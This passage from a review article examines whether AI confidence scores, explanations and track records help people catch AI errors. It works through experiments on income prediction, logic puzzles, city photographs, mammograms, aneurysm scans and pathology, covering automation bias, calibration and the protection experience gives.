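Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy didn't improve because people struggled with the same profiles as the model. A low score was a cue to rely on their own judgment in the cases where that judgment was poor. Since there were only two possible answers, the model's confidence never fell below 50%, so even a low score gave no reason to choose the opposite answer. It could help only people who had a better basis for their answer than the model's prediction.

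They needed *complementary knowledge*, which lets a person get right the cases that the AI gets wrong. Researchers judge it by how much human and AI errors overlap. A hypothetical example shows why it matters. Two reviewers are each right on 65 of 100 items when working alone, and each uses an AI that is right on 75. The display flags 40 items as doubtful, including 15 of the AI's 25 errors. Both reviewers follow the AI on unflagged items and use their own answers on flagged ones.

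| | Reviewer A: errors overlap | Reviewer B: errors differ |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, of 100 | 65 | 65 |
| Right alone on the AI's errors, of 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Right on flagged items, of 40 (AI: 25) | 23 | 27 |
| Final accuracy (AI alone: 75%) | 73% | 77% |
| AI errors caught, of 25 | 3 | 12 |

The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer does equally well on flagged and unflagged errors. Reviewer A would do better to follow the AI every time. The flags help Reviewer B, but B still loses eight correct answers by deferring to the AI on its ten confident, unflagged errors.

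Zhang and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, though the gap was smaller in the low bands. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because average accuracy in a band doesn't show whether people and the model missed the same profiles. A direct test would count how often people were right when the model was wrong.

### What the study's limits leave open

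Some features of the experiment made a benefit more likely. The scores were well calibrated, which is often not the case in practice, and participants got feedback after every profile, unlike most reviewers at work. Accuracy still did not improve, which suggests that confidence scores may not improve it in practice either.

Other features of the study also made it harder for confidence scores to improve accuracy. The participants were not experts, and the numbers beside the attributes came from the model's training data, so people received a simpler version of the information the model already had. Hiding marital status from one model was meant to give people an advantage, but that model was still 83% accurate, only one percentage point below the full model, so the extra attribute gave people little advantage.

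The possible gain was also small. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate it. In the paper's model, a person and an AI each have some evidence, and some of it may be common to both. Someone with an amount of evidence τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracies of 65% and 75% correspond to τ of about 0.30 and 0.91.

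If the person and the AI share no evidence, the amounts add up to 1.21, and a person who combined them perfectly would be right about 78% of the time. If the AI already has all of the person's evidence, combining them perfectly gives 75%, the same as the AI alone. A person who overlooks the overlap counts the shared evidence twice and drops to about 74%. Kong and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect*. It can lead reviewers to find agreement with an AI more reassuring than they should.

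The experiment compared 36 people who saw the score with 36 who did not, so it could easily have missed a gain of three points. Even if participants' results varied only by chance, a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a true difference of about four points or more.

A larger experiment did find a small gain in accuracy. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested 445 people on census incomes, credit risks or student grades. Those who saw the AI's prediction with its uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw the prediction alone (p = .049). Before the experiment, the researchers had checked the uncertainty estimates against the true answers, which nobody can do for new cases. Only 7 of 148 people who saw the uncertainty beat the AI's accuracy, compared with 2 of 150 who saw only predictions.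 Marusich and colleagues think few people beat the AI because both had the same information. They give no separate results for the cases the AI got wrong.

### Adding explanations to the score

Reviewers may need reasons as well as a confidence score. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that earlier studies of AI explanations had mostly used AIs that were more accurate than people. In those studies, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone. One was Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for which Bansal's team put the combined accuracy at 73%. Bansal's team therefore picked test items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

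Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's answer and confidence, with or without an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. The explanation highlighted influential words or phrases in the reviews, and for the law questions it was a short written argument.

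People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better on all three tasks than either the AI or people alone. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Confidence was also a good guide to errors, since seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews were in the less confident half. But no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the score.

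None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over confidence alone. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A beer review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means people caught a smaller share of its errors.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful recommendations, but didn't significantly raise their final accuracy. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and the method didn't warn them about errors the AI made when its confidence score was high.

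Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's top answer raised accuracy by 5% over confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already judge these reviews correctly, so they noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. But they also write that human and AI errors overlapped more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

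### Testing complementary knowledge directly

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, varied whether people had information the AI lacked. In their first experiment, people estimated house prices with help from an AI that had figures such as size and number of bedrooms but no photographs. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. People who saw only the same figures and the AI's estimate were off by $160,095, which was not significantly better. Those who also saw a photograph were off by $148,009, a significant improvement.

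The second experiment is closer to the example of the two reviewers. In it, 144 people tried to identify objects in 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs, each of which was wrong on four images. The researchers had trained the second AI to do well on images that people found hard, so its errors tended to be on images that people found easy. We can calculate a catch rate from the researchers' averages.

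| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors that people got right alone | 24% | 93% |
| AI's errors that people got right alone and in the final answer | 14% | 82% |
| Images where the AI was right and the final answer wrong | at least 1.8% | at least 9.9% |
| Final error rate (AI alone: 26.7%) | 24.7% | 14.6% |

People caught errors at very different rates with two equally accurate AIs. They also rejected more right answers from the complementary AI, but the additional errors they caught far outweighed this. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' account, though Hemmer and colleagues did not test whether a confidence score would have helped. The result also depended on the errors being obvious to people. Subtle errors are more like those of the ordinary AI, most of which people also made when working alone.

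In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), 703 people guessed whether a card drawn from a pile would be red or black. They saw 21 of the pile's 65 cards before guessing, and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's confidence that the card was red. In three groups the AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated, and only the choice of visible cards differed. In the first group, the visible cards misled people in the same direction as the AI. If the pile had fewer red cards than the AI's confidence implied, people tended to see too many red ones. In the other two groups, the visible cards were either unbiased or misled people in the opposite direction. People in these two groups who had first chosen the less likely colour corrected themselves more often than those in the first group, by at least 15 percentage points.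 This result measures how well the AI helped people fix their own errors. The study gives no overall rate at which people caught the AI's errors.

Complementary knowledge doesn't help much if the cue marks the wrong items. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people reviewed recorded turns of a puzzle game. They could not see the board, but they knew the target pattern, which the AI placing the pieces did not. With only the AI's usual short message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and, on turns the researchers knew to be wrong, an expression of doubt, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But when the expressions of doubt followed the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying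 errors (AUROC about 0.55), they did not improve people's decisions.

People may also have little knowledge that a strong model lacks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with online participants on questions about general knowledge, science, long documents and deception. The model was wrong on about 31% of the test items, but items where it was wrong and most people were right made up only 8.9% of the test. Even if people had known exactly when to step in, their unaided answers would have corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors.

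Xu and colleagues showed other participants the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the items where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. People also improved by 5.3 points on items the model had answered incorrectly, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

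## Logic puzzles: what happens when the stated confidence is wrong

The confidence scores in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment were well calibrated, unlike many real ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave people advice with confidence labels that were often deliberately wrong. People followed the confident advice whether or not its label was right.

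### The experiment

The researchers asked 184 adults to solve 20 fairly hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, then saw the puzzle again with an AI's suggestion and a label for its confidence (high, medium or low), and could change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. It was still more accurate than most participants' own judgment, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone.

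On eight puzzles, right suggestions had a high confidence label and wrong ones had a low confidence label. On seven, the labels were reversed. The remaining five suggestions had a medium confidence label.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice where the labels matched (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), and by 2 points where they didn't (0 to 4). Accuracy fell on the puzzles where the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence.

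Fregosi and colleagues also calculated two measures of bias. Their measure of automation bias covers people who first chose the right answer and then saw wrong advice. It is roughly the number who gave up their answer divided by the number who kept it. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. This means that about one person in eight gave up a right answer after low-confidence advice, and about one in three after high-confidence advice.

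The other measure, conservatism bias, covers people who started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice. It is roughly the number who stayed wrong divided by the number who corrected themselves. This ratio was 0.53 when the advice was labeled high confidence and 5.96 when it was labeled low confidence. If people solved about a quarter of the puzzles alone, as in the pilot, these ratios mean that about 62% accepted correct advice labeled high confidence and about 18% accepted it when it was labeled low confidence.

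Neither ratio measures how often participants caught the AI's errors. Most participants began with a wrong answer, and the automation-bias ratio leaves out anyone who swapped one wrong answer for another that the AI suggested. The 20-point gain is also a poor measure of error catching. Wrong advice can't correct a wrong answer, so almost all of the gain must have come from people accepting correct advice.

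### Why matched labels are not the same as a calibrated AI

Fregosi and colleagues call the AI "calibrated" on the eight puzzles with matching labels, but its labels were much more reliable than calibration requires. A calibrated system that states 80% confidence is still wrong on one item in five. On these eight puzzles, every high label came with right advice and every low label with wrong advice, so the labels separated right from wrong advice perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0). On the seven mismatched puzzles, the AUROC was 0. Real systems fall in between, so the 20-point gain probably overstates what better calibration would achieve in practice.

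The mix of right and wrong advice can't explain the larger gain on the matched set. People have more to gain where more of the advice is right, but the matched set had the smaller share of right advice. The paper doesn't state the mix, but it can be worked out from the average usefulness ratings. The paper gives these for the same 15 puzzles twice, once by whether the label matched and once by whether it was high or low. The averages agree only if seven puzzles had high labels and eight had low ones. The matched and mismatched sets must then have contained the same number of right suggestions, and the bias ratios point to four in each. That leaves four wrong suggestions in the matched set and three in the mismatched set, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 50% on the first and 57% on the second.

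Overall, the labels barely distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. Four of the seven suggestions with high confidence were right, as were two of the five with medium confidence and four of the eight with low confidence. Over all 20 puzzles, that is an AUROC of about 0.53, where chance is 0.5. Participants saw the two sets mixed together, as advice from a single AI. The experiment therefore compares puzzles on which a nearly useless label happened to be right with puzzles on which it happened to be wrong, rather than a good AI with a bad one. People tended to follow high labels and discount low ones, which helped them on the first group and hurt them on the second.

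The paper reports that automation bias was higher with mismatched labels and also higher with high confidence, with a ratio of 0.46 for both. These are one finding about the same cases, because wrong advice with a high-confidence label is mismatched by definition.

No group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show whether the labels helped overall. Average accuracy on the 15 puzzles with high or low labels rose by about 12 points, but the AI was right about twice as often as its users, so its advice would probably have helped without labels.

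The puzzles may also have contributed to the gap. The two sets contained different puzzles, and some right answers are easier to recognize than others once pointed out. Everyone solved the puzzles in the same order, and none of the first three came with wrong or mismatched advice. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend a random order in future. The narrow confidence intervals reflect the number of people, not the number of puzzles. By the count above, the result for confident wrong advice depends on only three puzzles, so one unusually tempting wrong answer could have changed it substantially.

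Participants found the advice slightly more useful when the labels matched, rating it 2.21 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.09 when they didn't. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed the mismatch. The confidence level shown had a much larger effect, with average ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

### People do not notice an overconfident AI

A score can also be too high or too low on average, which is poor calibration in the ordinary sense. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this, with 126 people each. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, but its average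 confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (well calibrated) and 80% for a third (overconfident).

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. The researchers then asked them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, which is no better than guessing among three options. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. The three groups also trusted the AI about equally.

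On the next 30 photographs, however, people with the overconfident AI switched to wrong suggestions more often than people with the well-calibrated AI did, and people with the underconfident AI adopted fewer correct suggestions than the well-calibrated group. The AI's advice improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both miscalibrated groups, compared with 12 in the well-calibrated group.

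In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice round which kind of AI they had. Participants also learned after each practice photograph whether they had been right, and saw overall accuracy at the end of the round. About three quarters now recognized the overconfident or underconfident AI as such.

| AI's average confidence | Told about it? | Misuse: switching to wrong advice | Disuse: not switching to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
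|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The differences between the rows are more meaningful than the percentages. The paper defines misuse as a share of tasks, but the AI was wrong on only 30% of the photographs, so the 41% figure can't be a share of all photographs. The disuse figures seem to include people who already had the right answer. Readers can't get a catch rate directly from either column.

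The warning about overconfidence reduced misuse from 41% to 32% but increased disuse from 73% to 80%. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the small improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The warning about underconfidence had no significant effect on misuse, disuse or accuracy.

Both warnings made people trust the AI less. Lower trust in its confidence scores was reasonable, but people also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. With the overconfident AI, average trust in the answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. The wording may have made this worse, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

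The warning about overconfidence might still be worthwhile for reviewers whose main job is to catch errors. People who received it accepted wrong advice less often, and in some jobs a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary check. But the people with and without the warning were in two separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to get it or not. The warning also came with feedback on the practice photographs, so either could have caused the change.

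Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that making an AI seem more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy. People often make too little use of good advice, and an exaggerated confidence score may lead them to follow it more, although it also leads them to follow the AI's confident errors.

### When the less accurate AI is the better partner

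Rescaling can correct scores that are ten points too high, but it can't fix poor discrimination. In the experiment with coloured dots, good discrimination made up for lower accuracy. Li and Steyvers give a mathematical argument for why this happens.

Suppose the AI is right with probability θ. On a log-odds scale, its confidence is normally distributed among right answers and among wrong ones, with the same standard deviation but a lower mean for wrong answers. The means are d standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

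The person is right with probability c on every item. The best strategy is to follow the AI whenever its stated confidence implies a better chance of being right than c, and otherwise to keep one's own answer. Final accuracy is then

θ·(1 − Φ(r)) + c·[θ·Φ(r) + (1 − θ)·Φ(r + d)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2 and logit p is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that the person sets aside, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that the person sets aside.

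For example, a person who is right 60% of the time could work with an AI that is right 75% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.60, or with one that is right 70% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.90. The formula gives these results for 100 items:

| | AI right on 75, AUROC 0.60 | AI right on 70, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 25 | 30 |
| AI errors that the person sets aside | 1 | 22 |
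| Right AI answers that the person sets aside | 1 | 9 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 | 80 |

The first AI's confidence scores are so uninformative that the person does best by following it almost every time, which lets nearly every error through. The second AI makes more errors but gives most of them low confidence scores.

The formula describes an ideal user, who knows exactly what each confidence score means and how accurate their own answers are. Li and Steyvers treat its result as an upper limit. The formula also assumes that people are as accurate on the AI's errors as on everything else, which the income experiments gave reason to doubt. If the person in the example were right on only 30% of the AI errors they set aside, the total for the second AI would fall to about 73, and the more accurate AI would become the better choice.

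The advantage also disappears when people know almost nothing about the task, because they should then follow the AI whatever its confidence. Developers may not often have to choose between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found that accuracy and discrimination mostly rose together (a correlation of 0.84), though a few variants with low accuracy discriminated well.

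### Learning to read the score from feedback

Users may be able to learn what an AI's 80% confidence means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence score could help them judge.

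The AI was right half the time. One group saw ordinary confidence scores, high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A second group saw all the scores shifted up (overconfident), and a third saw them all shifted down (underconfident). The last group saw a reversed scale, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 | Wrong AI answers accepted, early | Wrong AI answers accepted, late |
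|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% | 48% | 18% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 62% | 19% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 68% | 35% |

People with the underconfident AI improved similarly, from 62% to 88% correct. The table also gives catch rates, because in this task people catch a wrong answer by calling it wrong. With the overconfident AI, the catch rate rose from 38% to 81%.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants got 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials correct, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn had mostly stopped using the score, but they had not learned to read it in reverse.

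Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the stated confidence into their own estimate:

log odds of the estimate = b + w × log odds of the stated confidence.

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to the score. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the difference between the estimate and what happened. A confident mistake therefore lowers trust a lot, while a mistake the person already expected changes little. According to the fitted model, people with the overconfident AI at first took a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right, and by the end about 32%. The true chance was close to zero, so they had corrected only part of the error.

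These results look much better than those with the city photographs, but the task was also much easier. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal user could have been correct 97% of the time. People only had to find the right cut-off, and hardly any wrong answers scored above it. Practice would not help a reviewer catch an error that has the same score as a right answer. Unlike most reviewers, participants also got feedback on every trial and had no opinions of their own to weigh against the AI's.

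### Showing accuracy on similar past cases

If users can't learn from experience how reliable a score is, the software could show them the AI's track record on cases like the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends this for doctors. It cites an experiment with 272 participants and concludes that the track record was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The experiment's detailed results don't support this conclusion very well.

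Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, describe the experiment. Participants recruited online decided whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and found out after each decision whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. There were five conditions:

- no AI
- the AI's prediction alone
- the prediction, after being told that the AI was 80% accurate overall
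- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction with the AI's accuracy on similar people, alongside its overall accuracy

The researchers found similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by attributes such as age and occupation, and the display showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group, for example 82.5%.

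Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with fair warning, with both the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people below 80%. On the other four, the confident errors, both were above 80%. They report the odds that people followed the AI on each kind of error. The table converts these odds into approximate percentages for a participant of average age with an average practice score.

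| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confident errors accepted | Doubtful errors accepted | Errors caught, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 84% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 88% | 70% | 1.7 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 94% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 91% | 48% | 2.4 |

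Only the last two groups were significantly more accurate than people with no AI. Wang's article is right that stating overall accuracy did not significantly help and that stating accuracy on similar people did. But a plain confidence score helped at least as much.

People were more likely to accept confident errors when they saw either a confidence score or accuracy on similar people than when they saw the prediction alone, and both increases were statistically significant. The increase was slightly smaller with accuracy on similar people, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. This gives only weak support to the claim that accuracy on similar people was especially valuable for confident errors, and only in comparison with a confidence score.

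The overall catch rate hardly changed, because the extra errors people caught when scores were low offset the ones they missed when scores were high. With the prediction alone, people caught about 27% of all errors. With confidence scores, they caught about 50% of the errors with low scores and 6% of those with high scores. By the break-even formula for flags, about 47% of the errors had to have low scores to raise the catch rate, and the researchers had arranged for 50% to have them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the 32 profiles on which the AI was right, where people followed the AI about 96% of the time with a confidence score and 93% without one.

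Accuracy on similar cases could be most useful where it disagrees with the confidence score. An AI may give high confidence scores on a kind of case that it often gets wrong, and a record of past mistakes would show the problem. The experiment could not test whether this helps, because Behzad and colleagues picked only profiles on which both numbers were above 80% or both were below it. The record might also not be good enough, since their decision tree was only 66% accurate at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct predictions.

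## Medical images: suspicion scores and wrong AI suggestions

Most people in the income, photograph and puzzle experiments had no special training for the task. Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, and pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, train for years to do the work the AI does, but wrong suggestions mislead them too, especially early in their careers. The scores on their screens often describe something other than the AI's confidence.

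### What the software shows

Many programs that mark suspicious spots on medical images also give a *suspicion score*, such as "high" or "87%", for each mark or for the whole scan. Others suggest a category from a scale that doctors already use, which in breast imaging is BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System).

| BI-RADS category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
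| 1 | Nothing to report | Close to 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Close to 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Another scan within months |
| 4 | Suspicious | 2% to 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

A suspicion score rates the finding, not the reliability of the AI, so low suspicion does not mean low confidence. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of cancer, the prediction is least certain at 50%, and a score of 2% predicts no cancer with the same certainty that 98% predicts cancer. If a breast with a score of 2% does contain a cancer, the score is a confident error that reassures the reader instead of warning them.

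Doctors tend to blur suspicion and confidence. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they most wanted a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the suspicious areas) and a confidence level for each finding. One liked the heatmap because it showed how suspicious the AI rated each spot. Another cared only a little about the confidence level.

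### Wrong categories on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how much wrong suggestions influence radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

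Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. They caught wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists did, but still missed more than half of them. The experiment did not test a confidence display, so it leaves open whether a confidence score would reduce these errors.

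### Risk estimates for breast cases

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave readers a percentage instead. Twenty radiology residents (doctors in training) judged 15 invented cases, of which five were benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Each case was a written report of a woman's history and her mammogram or ultrasound findings, with no images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two breast radiologists edited them and agreed on the right category and next step.

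With each report, residents saw an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. Every case had two versions. In one, the estimate agreed with the experts. In the other, the estimate differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points, and its interpretation was also wrong. Each resident saw only one version of a case. They assigned a BI-RADS category, chose what to do next (biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan soon or routine screening) and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate.

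Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

| | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right category, early residents | 57% | 39% |
| Right category, advanced residents | 88% | 85% |
| Right next step, early residents | 77% | 45% |
| Right next step, advanced residents | 91% | 89% |
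| Right next step in malignant cases, early residents | 92% | 48% |
| Right next step in malignant cases, advanced residents | 88% | 96% |

Across all residents, wrong estimates lowered the share of correct next steps from 84% to 67%. The share of correct categories fell from 73% to 62%, just short of statistical significance. The right-hand column shows how often residents caught the error, since a resident who answered correctly had not followed the wrong estimate. Early residents caught fewer than half of the errors, and advanced residents caught almost nine in ten. The malignant cases are the most worrying because the wrong estimate made a cancer look less dangerous than it was.

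Advanced residents usually knew when the estimate was wrong. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. Early residents' median fell only from 4 to 3.

Some residents categorized a case correctly but still followed the AI's wrong estimate when choosing the next step. This happened in 18 of the 93 times (19.4%) that residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate. Atman and colleagues interpret this as a delegation of responsibility, in which trainees rely on the number for reassurance once a decision affects the patient. If they are right, a reviewer who corrects the AI's label may still be influenced by the AI.

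The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it looks. No group worked without an estimate, and residents chose the wrong next step in 16% of cases even when the estimate was right, so some of the 18 might have gone wrong anyway. Atman and colleagues also report that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but their own totals contradict this. In the 150 evaluations with wrong estimates, residents chose the right next step 101 times. They can have chosen the right category in at most 75 of those, so at least 26 of the 150 (17%) had this combination.

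Some of the estimates that Atman and colleagues counted as right may also have misled residents. The researchers matched intermediate cases, BI-RADS category 3, with risks of 33% to 66%. In practice, category 3 means a risk of no more than 2%, and a doctor who believed that the risk was 50% would order a biopsy.

Half of the estimates were wrong by a wide margin, which should make errors easier to catch than in practice, where they are rarer and often subtler. The early residents' 45%, already low, and the advanced residents' 89% would therefore probably both be lower in practice. The residents also worked from written reports, so they did not have to find and describe the abnormality in the image, which is the hardest part of the job.

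### Marks and suspicion levels on real scans

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) used real mammograms and commercial software. Ten residents with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging first assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the same images with their earlier answers, the software's marks and one of four suspicion levels (none, low, medium or high).

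The residents changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, upward 125 times and downward 91 times. On average, the changes improved their readings. Of the breasts that two experts placed in category 4 or 5, the residents placed 72% in those categories without AI and 82% with it, without noticeably more false alarms.

Residents changed their confidence in their own answers about twice as often, in 19.2% of readings, and more often upward than downward. Atman and colleagues report from the same study that when only the confidence changed, residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83% of the time, rather than something they had seen on a second look. A reader who becomes more confident without looking at the image again is less likely to catch an error.

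Cîrlig and colleagues had no control group that reread the images without AI, so some of the changes may have come from a second look alone. They judged the residents against the experts' opinion instead of biopsy results, and their planned outcomes did not include a catch rate.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* reports a similar effect with dental X-rays. With AI support, readers became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so their confidence became a poorer guide to their mistakes. The gap stayed wider among dental radiologists.

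False marks can also make readers worry about healthy tissue. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial program and once without. Ten of the scans had a false mark. The researchers first showed the readers five examples with correct marks to build trust, and told them to look at the marks before the original images.

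The table gives the readers' opinions of the vessels with false marks. Each group had three readers, so there were 30 ratings per group.

| Readers | "Certainly no aneurysm", without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm", with false mark | Advised a follow-up MRI, without AI | Advised a follow-up MRI, with false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
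| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The changes were statistically significant only among inexperienced readers, who were residents with a year or less in neuroradiology. But these readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Every group read faster with the software, by about a quarter on average.

Two radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they didn't believe, because of the legal risk if they were wrong. Legal risk can therefore also lead a doctor to act on an error they have caught.

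Kim and colleagues chose the scans for the software's true and false marks, not for aneurysms it had missed. Many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might have missed. If they are wrong, they won't be able to tell from the screen, because a missed aneurysm has no mark or score.

### How much experience protects

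Experience helped in all three experiments with deliberately chosen errors, but by very different amounts. Wrong AI suggestions did not change the judgments of the very experienced readers of brain scans, while the most experienced readers of mammograms accepted more than half of the wrong categories. Advanced residents caught 89% of the wrong risk estimates, although they had far less experience than those mammogram readers.

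Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents had a written description of the findings and an estimate that was far off. Mammogram readers had to judge the image themselves, and the boundary between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be a matter of opinion. Experience protects best against AI errors that are obvious to an expert, and will probably help less with subtle ones.

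Pathologists follow the same pattern. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a figure that helps laboratories decide whether a genetic test will be reliable. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less.

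In about 7% of the AI-aided estimates, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI figure. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have accepted a larger share of the AI's errors. Half of the images had a time limit. The limit did not make these changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it did lead experts to rely on the AI more and make larger errors.

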